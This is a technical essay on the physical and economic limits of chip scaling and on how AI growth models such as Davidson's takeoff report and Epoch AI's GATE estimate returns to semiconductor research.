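In Soft Machines, Richard Jones divided research spending by the growth in processor performance and found that the inflation-adjusted cost of doubling performance rose about 18 percent a year. The rate was similar for the whole industry and for Intel alone. He calls the method a bit crude because he used yearly figures without smoothing them. Much of the increase comes from slower progress, since performance doubles in 1.7 years at 52 percent annual growth but takes 8 years at 9 percent.

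He projected that the next doubling would cost more than $100 billion and thought the industry was close to the point where such spending would no longer pay. At its 2015 rate of $12 billion a year, Intel would spend nearly that much on research in eight years. But whether the industry can afford it also depends on sales. Spread over eight years, $100 billion is $12.5 billion a year, or about 7 percent of TSMC's annual sales at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. The boom in AI chips has postponed the limit he expected, though it hasn't made research more productive.

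The boom has also shifted research towards chip architecture. Nvidia spent $10 billion on Blackwell, which is not far below Intel's entire research budget for 2015. This shift fits the closed-routes reading. It also means that the 6.8 percent growth rate, which comes from data ending in 2014, may be much too low for the research behind recent AI chips.

The table below shows how much this matters. It is based on the 32 percent yearly growth in AI computing per dollar over ten years, and on the assumption that cumulative chip research at the start equalled 15 years of research at the current rate.

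| Growth in yearly research input | Rise in cumulative research over ten years | r from cumulative research | r from dividing growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2.0-fold | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 15% | 2.5-fold | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 3.5-fold | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The highest rate is Wong et al.'s estimate, at SemiAnalysis, of growth in design effort per chip. If the whole industry's research had grown that fast, the return for AI chips would be about half of what the older spending data suggest. Research aimed at AI chips started from a much smaller base, so its cumulative total has probably grown faster than the rate in any of these rows. Counting only that research would lower the estimated return further, but would leave out the decades of general chip research on which AI chips depend.

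## Earlier predicted limits and the physical limits still ahead

If the two stalls closed only particular routes, we would expect engineers to have got past earlier limits in much the same way, and they often did. *Scaling Moore's Wall*, Khan's (2017) dissertation on the chip industry, traces failed predictions of the industry's limits back to 1959 and compares the people who made them to Chicken Little, who keeps warning that the sky is falling. But Khan thinks the latest warning is correct, and some of the earlier ones were correct too.

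### Limits that engineers got past

In 1962, J. T. Wallmark and S. M. Marcus of the electronics company RCA concluded that computer components could shrink only by another factor of two to five. They cited uneven doping, imprecise printing, heat and cosmic rays. Like other forecasters of the time, they assumed that nobody could make features smaller than a micrometre, or 1,000 nm. At the H100's density, a transistor and its share of the wiring fit in a square about 100 nm across.

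Heat did become a problem for the bipolar transistors of that era. Fast bipolar circuits draw current even when idle, so a denser chip runs hotter. Chipmakers eventually replaced bipolar transistors with field-effect transistors, the kind Dennard studied, which are switched by a voltage at the gate instead of a small current. In CMOS circuits, these transistors work in pairs with only one on at a time, so they use power mainly when they switch.

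The change from bipolar to field-effect transistors took decades. Bell Labs built a reliable field-effect transistor in 1960. Chips based on such transistors grew from under 2 percent of US companies' integrated-circuit sales in 1968 to over half in 1978. CMOS became standard for leading chips only at the end of the 1980s, and Khan dates IBM's first all-CMOS computer to 1996. Early field-effect transistors were considerably slower than bipolar ones, so switching meant losing some speed, but later shrinking made up for it. Horowitz (2014) says gates have become 100 times faster since the early CMOS processors.

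This case is a weak precedent for the stall of 2004. Field-effect transistors were compact and cheap to make, so companies had been improving them for about twenty years before heat pushed the rest of the industry to adopt them. No other switch had been developed that far by 2004.

Printing had a different limit. Chipmakers project patterns onto the wafer with light, and a standard formula gives the narrowest line they can print in a dense pattern:

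line width = k₁ × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ depends on the process and can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. In 1989 the US industry's research consortium expected that printing 150 nm lines, due around 2000, would need something like X-rays. Government advisers recommended developing X-ray printing, and the defence research agency DARPA helped fund it.

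Chipmakers kept using lenses instead. They moved to 193 nm ultraviolet lasers and later filled the gap between lens and wafer with water, which raised NA to 1.35. The formula then gives 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or 36 nm. They made finer patterns by printing the same layer in several passes.

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, which lowers the limit to about 10 nm even with an NA of only 0.33. Several consortia were working on EUV in the early 2000s, and in 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML to concentrate the effort. Volume production with EUV began only around 2019. Chipmakers got past the earlier limit, but the extra passes they needed while waiting for EUV raised the cost of each wafer and contributed to the stall in cost per transistor.

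Tunnelling through the gate insulator took less time to fix. In 1999 Packan, a researcher at Intel, listed it among three roadblocks for which the industry's roadmap had no known solution. From 2007, chipmakers replaced most of the silicon dioxide with a hafnium-based material. The gate's control over the channel depends on the insulator's dielectric constant divided by its thickness. This constant is about 4 for silicon dioxide and about 20 for hafnium oxide, so a hafnium oxide layer can be five times as thick and give the same control. Tunnelling falls exponentially with thickness, so the thicker layer leaks far less.

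A fivefold margin equals between four and five generations of thinning, each to 0.7 of the previous thickness. The real gain was smaller because a thin film of silicon dioxide remains underneath. The fix also required new metals for the gate.

The gate was also losing control of the channel as the drain's influence over it grew. Intel solved this with the FinFET, introduced at its 22 nm node in 2011 and 2012, in which the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides. The industry's 2001 roadmap had predicted that CMOS scaling "as it is known today" would end by the 22 nm node, which was literally correct because Intel changed the transistor's shape at that node.

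*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) shows how much FinFETs can reduce leakage. If each of the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked 10 nanoamps at 0.65 volts, as some flat transistors do, the chip would lose 520 of its 700 watts to leakage. At the much lower leakage that one study found for FinFETs, it would lose about 0.01 watts. Real chips probably save less, because designers can use the better control to lower the threshold voltage. Khan still describes leakage as a substantial part of total power.

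The industry calls these changes "equivalent scaling" because they were meant to replace the benefits of Dennard scaling, but they became expensive. Khan reports that chipmakers spent a much larger share of their sales on research in the 2000s than in earlier decades, and that the number of companies with factories at the newest node fell from 29 in 2001 to 8 in 2015.

### Limits that held

The 2003 roadmap projected that clock speeds would rise from about 3 GHz to 53 GHz by 2018. An H100 runs at 1.83 GHz, and the fastest desktop processors reach only around 6 GHz.

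Supply voltage has also fallen slowly, from 1–1.2 volts in the mid-2000s to around 0.7 volts now. Under Dennard's rules, that reduction would have taken one or one and a half generations, but it took about twenty years.

Engineers got past the other limits by changing a material, the shape of the transistor or the wavelength of light. The voltage floor depends on temperature, so none of those changes removes it. Intel claims that its 14 nm transistors need about 65 millivolts for each tenfold change in current. The minimum is 60 millivolts, so better shapes can lower that figure only slightly.

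Removing the floor would require a different kind of switch. In a tunnel transistor, electrons pass through the barrier instead of climbing over it, so the 60-millivolt minimum doesn't apply. The roadmap once suggested moving to such transistors sometime after 2020, but leading processors still use the conventional kind.

### Successes are easier to remember

Khan chose many of these cases to illustrate false alarms, so they aren't a fair sample of predicted limits. Failed replacements for silicon are less well known. IBM spent about fifteen years on computers built from superconducting switches called Josephson junctions and cancelled the project in 1983. Texas Instruments investigated transistors based on quantum effects in the 1980s and had closed the laboratory by the early 1990s. The roadmap has listed more than 20 possible successors to the CMOS transistor since 2001, and none has replaced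 it.

These projects show that research on successors often produces nothing the industry can use, and a growth model should include spending on that research in research input. Some of the projects failed because silicon kept improving faster than expected, so they aren't evidence that limits are hard to overcome.

The search for a successor was also small. In 2005 US chipmakers set up the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative to demonstrate a replacement by around 2020. It had about $20 million a year of public and private money. By 2015 Intel alone was spending $12 billion a year on research, 600 times as much. The failure to find a replacement is therefore weak evidence of what a large effort could achieve.

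People also tend to remember forecasts that proved too pessimistic and forget those that proved too optimistic, such as the 53 GHz forecast. The *More Moore White Paper* (2016), part of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), predicted that the spacing between gates would level off at 24 nm around 2024. Ho and colleagues report that the 2022 roadmap gave a spacing of 48 nm for the 3 nm node and predicted that it would shrink only to 38 nm by 2037.

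Whether engineers got past a limit also depends on whether the measure is density or cost per transistor. EUV and FinFETs allowed density to keep rising, so they were successes for Moore's law in its original meaning, but neither restored the old rate of decline in cost per transistor. The record is good evidence that a limit on one material or shape is often temporary, but much weaker evidence that the next solution will be as cheap as the last.

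### Reading a flat stretch

Chip density has not risen smoothly even when progress was fast. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, took the densest chip released each year by Fairchild and later Intel, from 1959 to 2013. They compared a steady exponential trend with a series of S-curves, each of which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. The formula for one S-curve is

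density = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − τ)))

K is the level where the curve flattens out, τ is the year it reaches half of K, and r sets how fast it rises. Going from 10 to 90 percent of K takes ln(81)/r years, or about 5.5 years if r is 0.8.

They found six waves, in each of which density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. They tentatively link the waves to inventions such as the silicon gate and ultraviolet laser printing. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the computing needs of genetics, similarly describes long exponential trends in computing as many overlapping S-curves.

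The six-wave pattern is less certain than it sounds. Burg and Ausubel used software that searched for steep rises followed by flat periods and favoured steady states, which made it more likely to find pauses. Six waves need 18 parameters to describe about 55 years of data from two related companies. Six waves still scored better than two on their statistical test, which penalises extra parameters, but the improvement was smaller than the one from the exponential trend to two waves.

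If the pattern is real, a short pause is weak evidence that progress has ended. Suppose density is flat in one year out of three while progress continues, and in every year once progress has ended. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, a single flat year raises the probability that progress has ended from 50 to 75 percent. A pause that outlasts all the earlier ones is much stronger evidence. Clock speeds have changed little for twenty years, and transistors have been getting cheaper much more slowly for over ten, so neither slowdown looks like an ordinary pause between waves.

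S-curves don't guarantee that another wave will follow. eeNews Europe's *How long has the semiconductor industry got?* reports that Burg and Ausubel expected at least two more. The H100 of 2022 fits that expectation, although a different company designed it. It has 98 million transistors per square millimetre, while the sixth wave levelled off at about 10 million. But the sixth wave was already slower than the fifth, taking 9.5 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its growth, compared with 4.9.

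### The Landauer limit

Physics also sets a minimum on the energy that ordinary computing uses. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which reduces the disorder inside the device. The surroundings have to gain at least as much disorder, in the form of heat. Rolf Landauer of IBM calculated in 1961 that the minimum heat per erased bit is

E = kT × ln 2

At 300 kelvin, the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Based on Ho and colleagues' figures, switching a CMOS gate takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules, around 35,000 times as much.

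A practical chip can't get close to that minimum, because random thermal motion would keep flipping its bits. The chance that heat pushes a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of 40 kT, the chance is about 4 in a billion billion, which still means around 60 errors a second if a tenth of an H100's transistors switch in each clock cycle. A barrier of 60 kT, which is 87 times the Landauer limit, reduces this to about one error every three months.

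The limit applies only to operations that discard information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle use less energy, but it would need very different circuits.

### The best possible CMOS processor

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient a processor could become if it still used CMOS transistors and discarded information in the usual way. They considered an operation on two 4-bit numbers and added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

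energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

| Assumption | Most favourable | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Transistors switched and wires charged per operation (N) | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre of wire (C) | 20 pF | 200 pF |
| Average wire length (L) | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The lowest N comes from a 4-bit multiplier circuit with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time. The highest N allows for control circuits and other overhead. Wire capacitance per metre has hardly changed since 2007, and nobody has yet found the tenfold improvement that the favourable figure assumes.

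At the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, transistors use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and wires use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which allows about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew thousands of random combinations and got an average of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their result is lower because a high value for either transistors or wires makes the total energy high, even when the other value is low.

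Ho and colleagues divided their 4-bit limit by 16 to compare it with the H100's 16-bit efficiency, because the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. The resulting limit is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, 207 times the H100's figure of about 1.4 × 10¹². The estimate could be off by about a factor of five either way, so they summarise the possible improvement as 50- to 1,000-fold.

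Newer chips have achieved some of this improvement. A chip that does 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 1,000 watts is 1.75 times as efficient as the H100, so roughly a 120-fold improvement remains. If efficiency kept growing 40 percent a year, that would take about 14 years.

The estimate is optimistic because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuit and leaves out the energy for fetching data from external memory, which in many current uses is far larger than the energy of the arithmetic. It also excludes analogue chips, optical connections, computing inside memory and carbon nanotubes, so some proposed successor technologies could exceed it.

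Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) puts conventional CMOS only about ten times away from its ultimate efficiency at the level of basic circuits, a much tighter limit than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Part of the difference may arise because Ho and colleagues also count savings from using fewer transistors per operation. However, the Sandia researchers work on reversible computing, and a nearer limit makes their alternative look more urgent.

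Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates room for about a hundredfold improvement with the current type of chip and a millionfold improvement with technology close to the Landauer limit. The first figure relies on Ho and colleagues' work, so it isn't independent support.

### Why the energy limit says little about cost

Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost $30,000 in August 2023, while five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. If energy efficiency rose 207-fold and the hardware still cost the same for a given speed, the total cost would fall by only 9 percent. Computing per dollar could therefore almost stop improving even if chips are still far from the energy limit.

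The most energy-efficient chips can also be expensive to use, because lowering the voltage saves energy but slows the transistors. Suppose a chip at very low voltage ran at a tenth of the speed of an H100. A buyer would need ten of them to match one H100. If each cost as much as an H100, the buyer would spend an extra $270,000 to save at most $3,000 of electricity.

The energy limit puts an upper bound on computing per dollar. Even if hardware were free, the electricity for five years of H100-level computing would cost about $15 at the estimated limit, compared with $33,000 for hardware and electricity now. At the 32 percent annual growth that Epoch AI reports, this 2,200-fold reduction would take nearly 28 years. Electricity will matter sooner if hardware prices fall, and Ho and colleagues note that its cost is already becoming comparable to the cost of making the chips, before sellers'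 markups.

### The proposed next steps

Most of the technologies that chipmakers and researchers are developing could fit more transistors into a given area or use less energy per operation. Only packaging has a clear way to lower costs soon.

| Technology | Status in late 2026 | Main benefit | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate-all-around transistors | Volume production | Shorter gates, less leakage | No clear reduction per transistor |
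| Power from the back of the wafer | Early production | Density, efficiency | Adds processing steps |
| Stacked transistors | Research | Density | Uncertain |
| Advanced packaging | Widely used in AI chips | Faster data movement | Can reduce waste |
| Two-dimensional materials | Laboratory circuits | Shorter gates | Unknown |
| Carbon nanotubes | Research | Speed, efficiency | Unknown |

In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel completely, which it does not do in a FinFET. IRDS expected the change to begin after 2019, and TSMC made it at its 2 nm node, which has been in volume production since 2025. IRDS also aimed for each new node to cut the cost per transistor by at least 35 percent, by halving the area per transistor while raising the cost of a wafer by at most 30 percent. TSMC's 2 nm node offers only about 1.15 times the density of 3 nm, so it would miss that target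 even if its wafers cost the same as 3 nm wafers.

Chips normally carry power and signals in the same layers of wiring above the transistors. Moving the power lines to the back of the wafer leaves more room for signals and gives power a shorter path to the transistors, which reduces voltage loss. Intel introduced this with its 18A process in 2025, and TSMC's version comes with A16, the node after 2 nm. Chipmakers have to thin the wafer and process both sides, which adds cost.

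Stacking the two transistors of a CMOS pair saves area without making either one smaller. IRDS had forecast that stacking would take over around 2024, when it expected shrinking transistors in a flat layout to reach its limit. In January 2026, a circuit with 1,000 stacked pairs still made a SemiAnalysis headline, while an AI chip needs tens of billions of transistors.

Flash memory shows that stacking can make chips cheaper. Its makers deposit many layers and then etch holes through all of them at once, so the layers share the most expensive steps. The IRDS reported that 64 layers were entering production in 2016 and that 256 seemed possible. Logic circuits are less regular, and if each layer needs its own printing and etching, doubling the layers nearly doubles the processing cost.

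Advanced packaging can save money because a defect ruins less silicon on a small die than on a large one. With one defect per 1,000 square millimetres, about 45 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies have no defects, compared with 67 percent of dies half that size. Using two smaller dies therefore cuts the cost of good silicon by a third, not counting the cost of joining them. Nvidia's Blackwell doesn't get this saving, because each of its two dies is about as large as a single die can be.

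Two-dimensional materials are crystals as thin as a single layer of molecules. Their thinness lets a gate keep control of a very short channel. Manufacturers could add them on top of finished silicon circuits because some of them form at temperatures below 400 °C. *Chips in the Flatland* (Trakarnvanich, Sanchali and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have built simple processors from them.

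They also propose a test for whether the new transistors beat silicon. Transistors with gates shorter than 10 nm should match or exceed silicon on at least three of five measures, including current, contact resistance and variation between devices. No published result had passed this test by May 2026. The best results come from single transistors, while a chip needs billions that behave alike. Researchers have made 150 mm wafers of one leading material, each with a quarter of the area of a standard silicon wafer.

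Carbon nanotubes are sheets of carbon rolled into tubes 1 or 2 nm across, and electrons travel through them with very little scattering. But about a third of tubes come out metallic when growth is uncontrolled, and a metallic tube can't be switched off. If a chip had 80 billion transistors with one tube each, and purification left one metallic tube in a million, 80,000 transistors would still be faulty.

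*The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (Bharadwaj, Thovelil and colleagues, 2025) says that before nanotube transistors can be used commercially, manufacturers still have to purify the nanotubes, make reliable contacts and stop the transistors' behaviour from drifting over time. The nanotube transistors it reviews need 73 to 94 millivolts for a tenfold change in current, compared with 65 to 70 for silicon FinFETs. Better nanotubes could close that gap, but the 60-millivolt minimum applies to them too.

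## Hardware returns in AI growth models

Growth models treat all chip research, including work on stacked transistors, packaging and nanotubes, as one activity, and they use a single equation to predict computing per dollar from research spending. The end of Dennard scaling and the stall in cost per transistor can therefore affect a forecast only through the numbers in that equation. Some modellers have used numbers that already account for both developments, but others probably haven't.

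### Davidson's estimate of 5.2

Bio Anchors, the forecasting framework that Davidson extended, projected that computing per dollar would double every 2.5 years. Open Philanthropy explains that Davidson replaced this projection with an estimate of the return to research, so hardware in his model improves faster when research spending grows faster.

Davidson made the calculation in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). He took Bloom and colleagues' narrow count of research spending by chip and equipment companies, extended it beyond 2015 at recent growth rates and adjusted it for inflation. He then divided growth in computing per dollar by growth in cumulative research.

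| Period | r | Growth in computing per dollar | Growth in cumulative research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 2006–2022, graphics chips | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

The growth rates are yearly and continuously compounded, so a rate of 28 percent means an increase of 32 percent each year, or a doubling every 2.5 years. The first three rows rely on values of computing per dollar for only three years (1970, 2008 and 2018). The last row uses Epoch AI's data on graphics chips, and Davidson takes its result, 5.2, as his median estimate.

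Epoch AI's growth model, *GATE* (2025), cites this estimate with a range of about 4.3 to 7.1. Those figures come from other periods and from hardware in general, so they don't measure the uncertainty in the figure for graphics chips. Davidson mentions them because the return could go back to its long-run level or could already be below its 2008–2018 level.

The 5.2 estimate of hardware returns already reflects both stalls. It covers a period that starts in 2006, shortly after chips hit the power wall, and ends ten years after transistors stopped getting much cheaper. Lowering the estimate because voltage stopped falling, or because 28 nm was the last node to make transistors much cheaper, would count the same slowdown twice. A good reason to lower it would have to be that a source of progress still working during those years has since run out.

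Specialised designs also contributed to the 5.2, though probably less than Nvidia's headline figures suggest. Growth of 28 percent a year gives about four doublings in a decade, while Nvidia's thousandfold gain in speed amounts to ten. Higher chip prices explain part of the gap, but the 28 percent rate is low enough to suggest that Epoch AI's data leave out most of the gain from narrower number formats and matrix instructions.

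In Davidson's figures, slower growth in research also contributed to the earlier slowdown. Growth in computing per dollar fell from 61 percent a year before 2008 to 23 percent afterward. If the return had stayed at its level before 2008, research growth of 5.4 percent would have raised computing per dollar by 39 percent a year. Slower research growth therefore accounts for 22 of the 38 lost percentage points, and a lower return for the other 16.

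### Whose research the return describes

The estimate of 5.2 compares progress in graphics chips with research by the whole semiconductor industry. Nvidia's research spending grew much faster than the industry's, by 14 percent a year from 2005 to 2021 according to Davidson. Dividing the 28 percent annual improvement in graphics chips by 14 percent gives a return of only 2. TSMC's research grew 4 to 5 percent a year, which would put the return at around 6.

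Davidson finds arguments for counting different research over different periods. Over a few years, the most relevant research is adapting existing manufacturing to AI. Over decades, chips may need new materials and new kinds of computing, so a much wider range of research matters. His model uses semiconductor research spending, about $80 billion in 2022, for both periods. He notes that the model may therefore underestimate progress in the short term and overestimate it later.

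A lower return doesn't always mean slower forecast growth. Nvidia's research grew 19 percent a year between 2016 and 2021, which at a return of 2 gives a forecast of 38 percent a year. Industry-wide research grew 5.4 percent a year, which at a return of 5.2 gives 28 percent. Combining Nvidia's return with the industry's research growth, or the reverse, gives a forecast that neither set of data supports.

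Davidson expects research spending to grow about 17 percent a year once investors and governments recognise what AI could be worth. With a return of 5.2, computing per dollar would eventually grow 88 percent a year, doubling every nine months. But the return applies to cumulative research, whose growth rate responds slowly to changes in spending. If yearly spending switches from 5 to 17 percent growth, cumulative research takes about eight years to reach 10 percent growth. Davidson thinks the actual delay may be shorter, because spending could also jump at the start.

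### The hardware equation in GATE

*GATE* simulates how investment in chips and research leads to automation and economic growth. Its hardware equation is the Jones law of motion with one more term:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−β) × I^λ × (log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H₀)

H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware can perform, and I is yearly research spending. H₀ is the value of H at the start of 2025, and H_max is its maximum possible value. The last term starts at 1 and falls to zero as H approaches H_max.

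| Parameter | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| H₀, operations per year per dollar | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| H_max, operations per year per dollar | 10²³ | 10²¹ to 10²⁵ |
| Yearly research spending at the start | $100 billion | $10 billion to $1 trillion |
| λ | 0.14 | 0.0625 to 1 |
| β | 0.0769 | 0.01 to 1 |

Epoch AI then sets θ at 0.192 so that H grows 27.5 percent a year at the start, almost the same rate as in Davidson's data on graphics chips. The stalls enter the model through this starting rate. The two exponents don't affect the starting rate, only how growth changes as chips improve and research spending rises.

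Erdil and colleagues estimated the exponent λ at about 0.4 for Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good records of its progress. Epoch AI multiplied this by 0.35, which gives 0.14, because doubling research spending doesn't double the amount of research labour. At 0.35, doubling spending raises labour by only 27 percent.

Epoch AI calculated β from Davidson's return of 5.2, as 0.4 / 5.2 = 0.0769. The discount for spending is therefore in λ but not in β. The return to spending in the finished equation is 0.14 / 0.0769, or about 1.8, although *GATE* cites Davidson's 5.2 as its source.

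Davidson measured research in inflation-adjusted dollars, so his 5.2 is already a return to spending. Keeping that return with a λ of 0.14 would require a β of about 0.027. Erdil and colleagues warn that heavy spending bids up the price of research, so that twice the money buys less than twice the work, which might justify the lower return. This is a good reason for caution about a sudden expansion, but a weaker reason to discount an estimate based on decades of actual spending, because the companies had already paid the higher wages.

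The ceiling reduces the return further. The table below compares four versions of the equation, all starting from growth of 27.5 percent a year. The second column shows how much yearly research spending must rise to keep that growth rate through a tenfold improvement in H. The third shows the growth rate after eight years in which research spending grows 17 percent a year, up from about 5 percent.

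| Version | Rise in yearly research needed | Growth after eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Return of 5.2, λ = 1, no ceiling | 1.6-fold | 55% |
| Return of 5.2, λ = 0.14, no ceiling | 1.6-fold | 31% |
| GATE's exponents, no ceiling | 3.5-fold | 28% |
| GATE's exponents and ceiling | 17-fold | 23% |

With GATE's default values, chips improve 10-fold when research rises 17-fold. That is 3.3 doublings of H for about 4.1 doublings of research, an effective return of 0.8. The first two rows show that r alone does not describe a fast expansion, even without a ceiling. Both have a return of 5.2, but growth doubles in one and hardly rises in the other, because a low λ means extra spending in any one year achieves little.

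Epoch AI derived the ceiling from Ho and colleagues' energy limit for CMOS processors, assuming electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour and hardware that lasts ten years. The appendix converts the energy limit from 4-bit to 16-bit operations, which lowers it 16-fold, but then uses the 4-bit figure in the final multiplication. The starting value of H is based on the H100's 16-bit speed, so the ceiling should use the 16-bit figure too. That puts the ceiling at about 10²², which is within the stated range but leaves room for about a 10,000-fold improvement instead of 100,000-fold.

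The stated ranges for λ and β allow a much wider range of returns than Davidson's 4.3 to 7.1. Combining the lowest λ with the highest β gives a return, r, of 0.06, and the opposite combination gives 100. Varying the two exponents separately therefore includes many histories that chip data rule out. Choosing r first and then λ would avoid this, because the past growth of chips and research constrains the ratio of the exponents much more than either one alone.

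### Chip research in later models

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops in AI development, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology or chip production. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the probability that each loop would sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production.

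In a simplified case, AI does all chip research and spending on the chips it runs on stays fixed. When computing per dollar doubles, the same money runs twice as many AI researchers. Growth speeds up if the return, r, is above 1, because the extra research more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the next improvement, and slows down if r is below 1. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) derives the equivalent condition for AI software and notes that Solomonoff and Moravec had earlier used the same reasoning for AI that speeds up Moore's law.

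By this test, the stalls matter less than the argument about them suggests. Davidson's return is far above 1 and would still be if it were halved. GATE's effective return of 0.8 is below 1, but the spending discount and the ceiling account for most of that reduction, not the historical record of chips. GATE can still produce accelerating growth because its research spending rises with the economy.

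Forethought's 65 percent is lower than a return of 5 would suggest on its own. Chip research also needs laboratories, test wafers and factories. Open Philanthropy reports Davidson's "wild guess" that unlimited AI researchers with no additional equipment would speed up hardware research by at most about 100-fold. Ord emphasises the time each cycle of a feedback loop takes, which has to keep shrinking towards zero for growth to approach infinity at a fixed date. Making an advanced chip takes months, so this time can't shrink very far without a change in manufacturing.

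*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models research as a network of fields in which progress in one makes researchers in others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, whether growth becomes explosive depends on labour's share of income, the share of tasks that AI has automated, and how quickly returns diminish in fields such as AI algorithms and computing hardware. If automation were equal across all sectors, the threshold for explosive growth would be only 13 percent of tasks.

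They took their estimates of research returns from Bloom and colleagues and from a 2024 study of AI algorithms. If their hardware figure is the one Bloom and colleagues calculated for chips, neither stall affects it, because that calculation assumes transistor counts grow at a constant rate. It gives a return of about 5, close to Davidson's 5.2, but the agreement is partly coincidental. Bloom and colleagues divided the growth of transistor counts since 1971 by a broader measure of research, while Davidson divided the growth of computing per dollar since 2006 by a narrower one.

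*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites computer hardware, along with agriculture and drug development, as a field where steady progress has required substantially more research labour. This is true, but it is about research productivity, which can fall as fast in a field with high returns, such as chips, as in one with low returns.

### Should a model use the historical return?

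The best argument for a lower return is that some recent gains can't be repeated. Nvidia's chips became about a thousand times faster in a decade, or ten doublings, and about six of those came from gains of this kind. Removing the same share from Davidson's estimate would cut the return from 5.2 to about 2.1. That correction would suit an estimate based on Nvidia's headline speeds, but it is probably too large for Davidson's, which is based on growth of 28 percent a year and so can't include much of those six doublings.

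The stall in cost per transistor supports only a small further reduction in the return, because the data already reflect most of its effect. Price per transistor was still falling about 4 percent a year during much of the period Davidson studied. If that decline stopped and nothing replaced it, growth in computing per dollar would fall from 28 to 24 percent a year, and the return would fall from 5.2 to 4.4.

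Changing the research series could reduce the estimated return by more. Companies that design AI chips have increased their research much faster than the industry as a whole, and they made some of the progress that Davidson attributes to slow growth in industry research. Counting more of their spending lowers the return towards 2. But a modeller who does this should also project faster growth in research, as the Nvidia example shows.

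Davidson gives several reasons for keeping the historical return of 5.2 despite the limits of current technology. He did not study the physics in detail and relied on the long-run relationship between research and results. At that return, progress already gets harder over time, since each doubling takes 14 percent more research than the one before. His model also lowers r as chips approach physical limits, and a new kind of hardware might improve faster than the current one.

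The history of chip limits gives this approach some support. Between 1970 and 2022, engineers replaced bipolar circuits, silicon dioxide insulators and flat transistors, so the research totals include the cost of finding those replacements and of some failed attempts. The return is therefore an average over easy and difficult periods. But Davidson's table gives a lower return after 2008 than before, which an average for all years since 1970 would ignore, so his choice of the more recent figure for graphics chips is easier to defend.

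Computing per dollar is also the right measure for these models because it determines how much AI a budget can run. It kept improving even as cost per transistor nearly stopped falling.

Developments since 2022 don't suggest that returns have collapsed. Davidson expected growth in cumulative research to slow towards 4 percent a year before any surge in investment, which would reduce growth in computing per dollar to about 21 percent a year. Epoch AI measured growth of 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, or 40 percent continuously compounded. With a return of 5.2, growth that fast would require cumulative research to grow 7.7 percent a year, which is plausible during an AI boom. The evidence is weak because most of the gain came from one generation of Nvidia chips, and lower prices per die account for part of it.

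### Three ways to write a slowdown

Economists usually write the growth of a technology as a power of its current level. Ord points out that this is one convenient choice among many. A modeller who thinks chip research has become less rewarding can change the equation in three ways, which give different forecasts even if they fit the past equally well.

The simplest change is to lower r, the return to research, and keep it constant. With λ at 1, raising β from 0.19 to 0.38 halves r from 5.2 to 2.6. Each doubling of cumulative research then always brings 2.6 doublings of computing per dollar. This fits the end of Dennard scaling, when one source of progress stopped and others continued.

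A model in which the return r falls as technology advances suits a field that is using up its best ideas. For example, r might drop by a fifth with every tenfold improvement, from 5.2 to 4.2 and then to 3.3, so that more research always helps, but by less each time. Davidson uses a version in which r approaches zero near the physical limits.

If a model includes a ceiling, no amount of research can improve chips beyond a fixed level. How growth slows as chips approach the ceiling matters as much as the ceiling's level. In the standard S-curve, which Ord gives as an example, growth is proportional to 1 − H/H_max. In *GATE*, growth depends on how many factors of ten remain before the ceiling.

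| Improvement so far, with a ceiling at 100,000-fold | Growth left, S-curve | Growth left, GATE's term |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 99.99% | 80% |
| 1,000-fold | 99% | 40% |
| 10,000-fold | 90% | 20% |

The S-curve hardly slows progress until chips are close to the limit, while the term in GATE slows it from the first year. Physics can provide an estimate of H_max, but it doesn't show which of these shapes is right.

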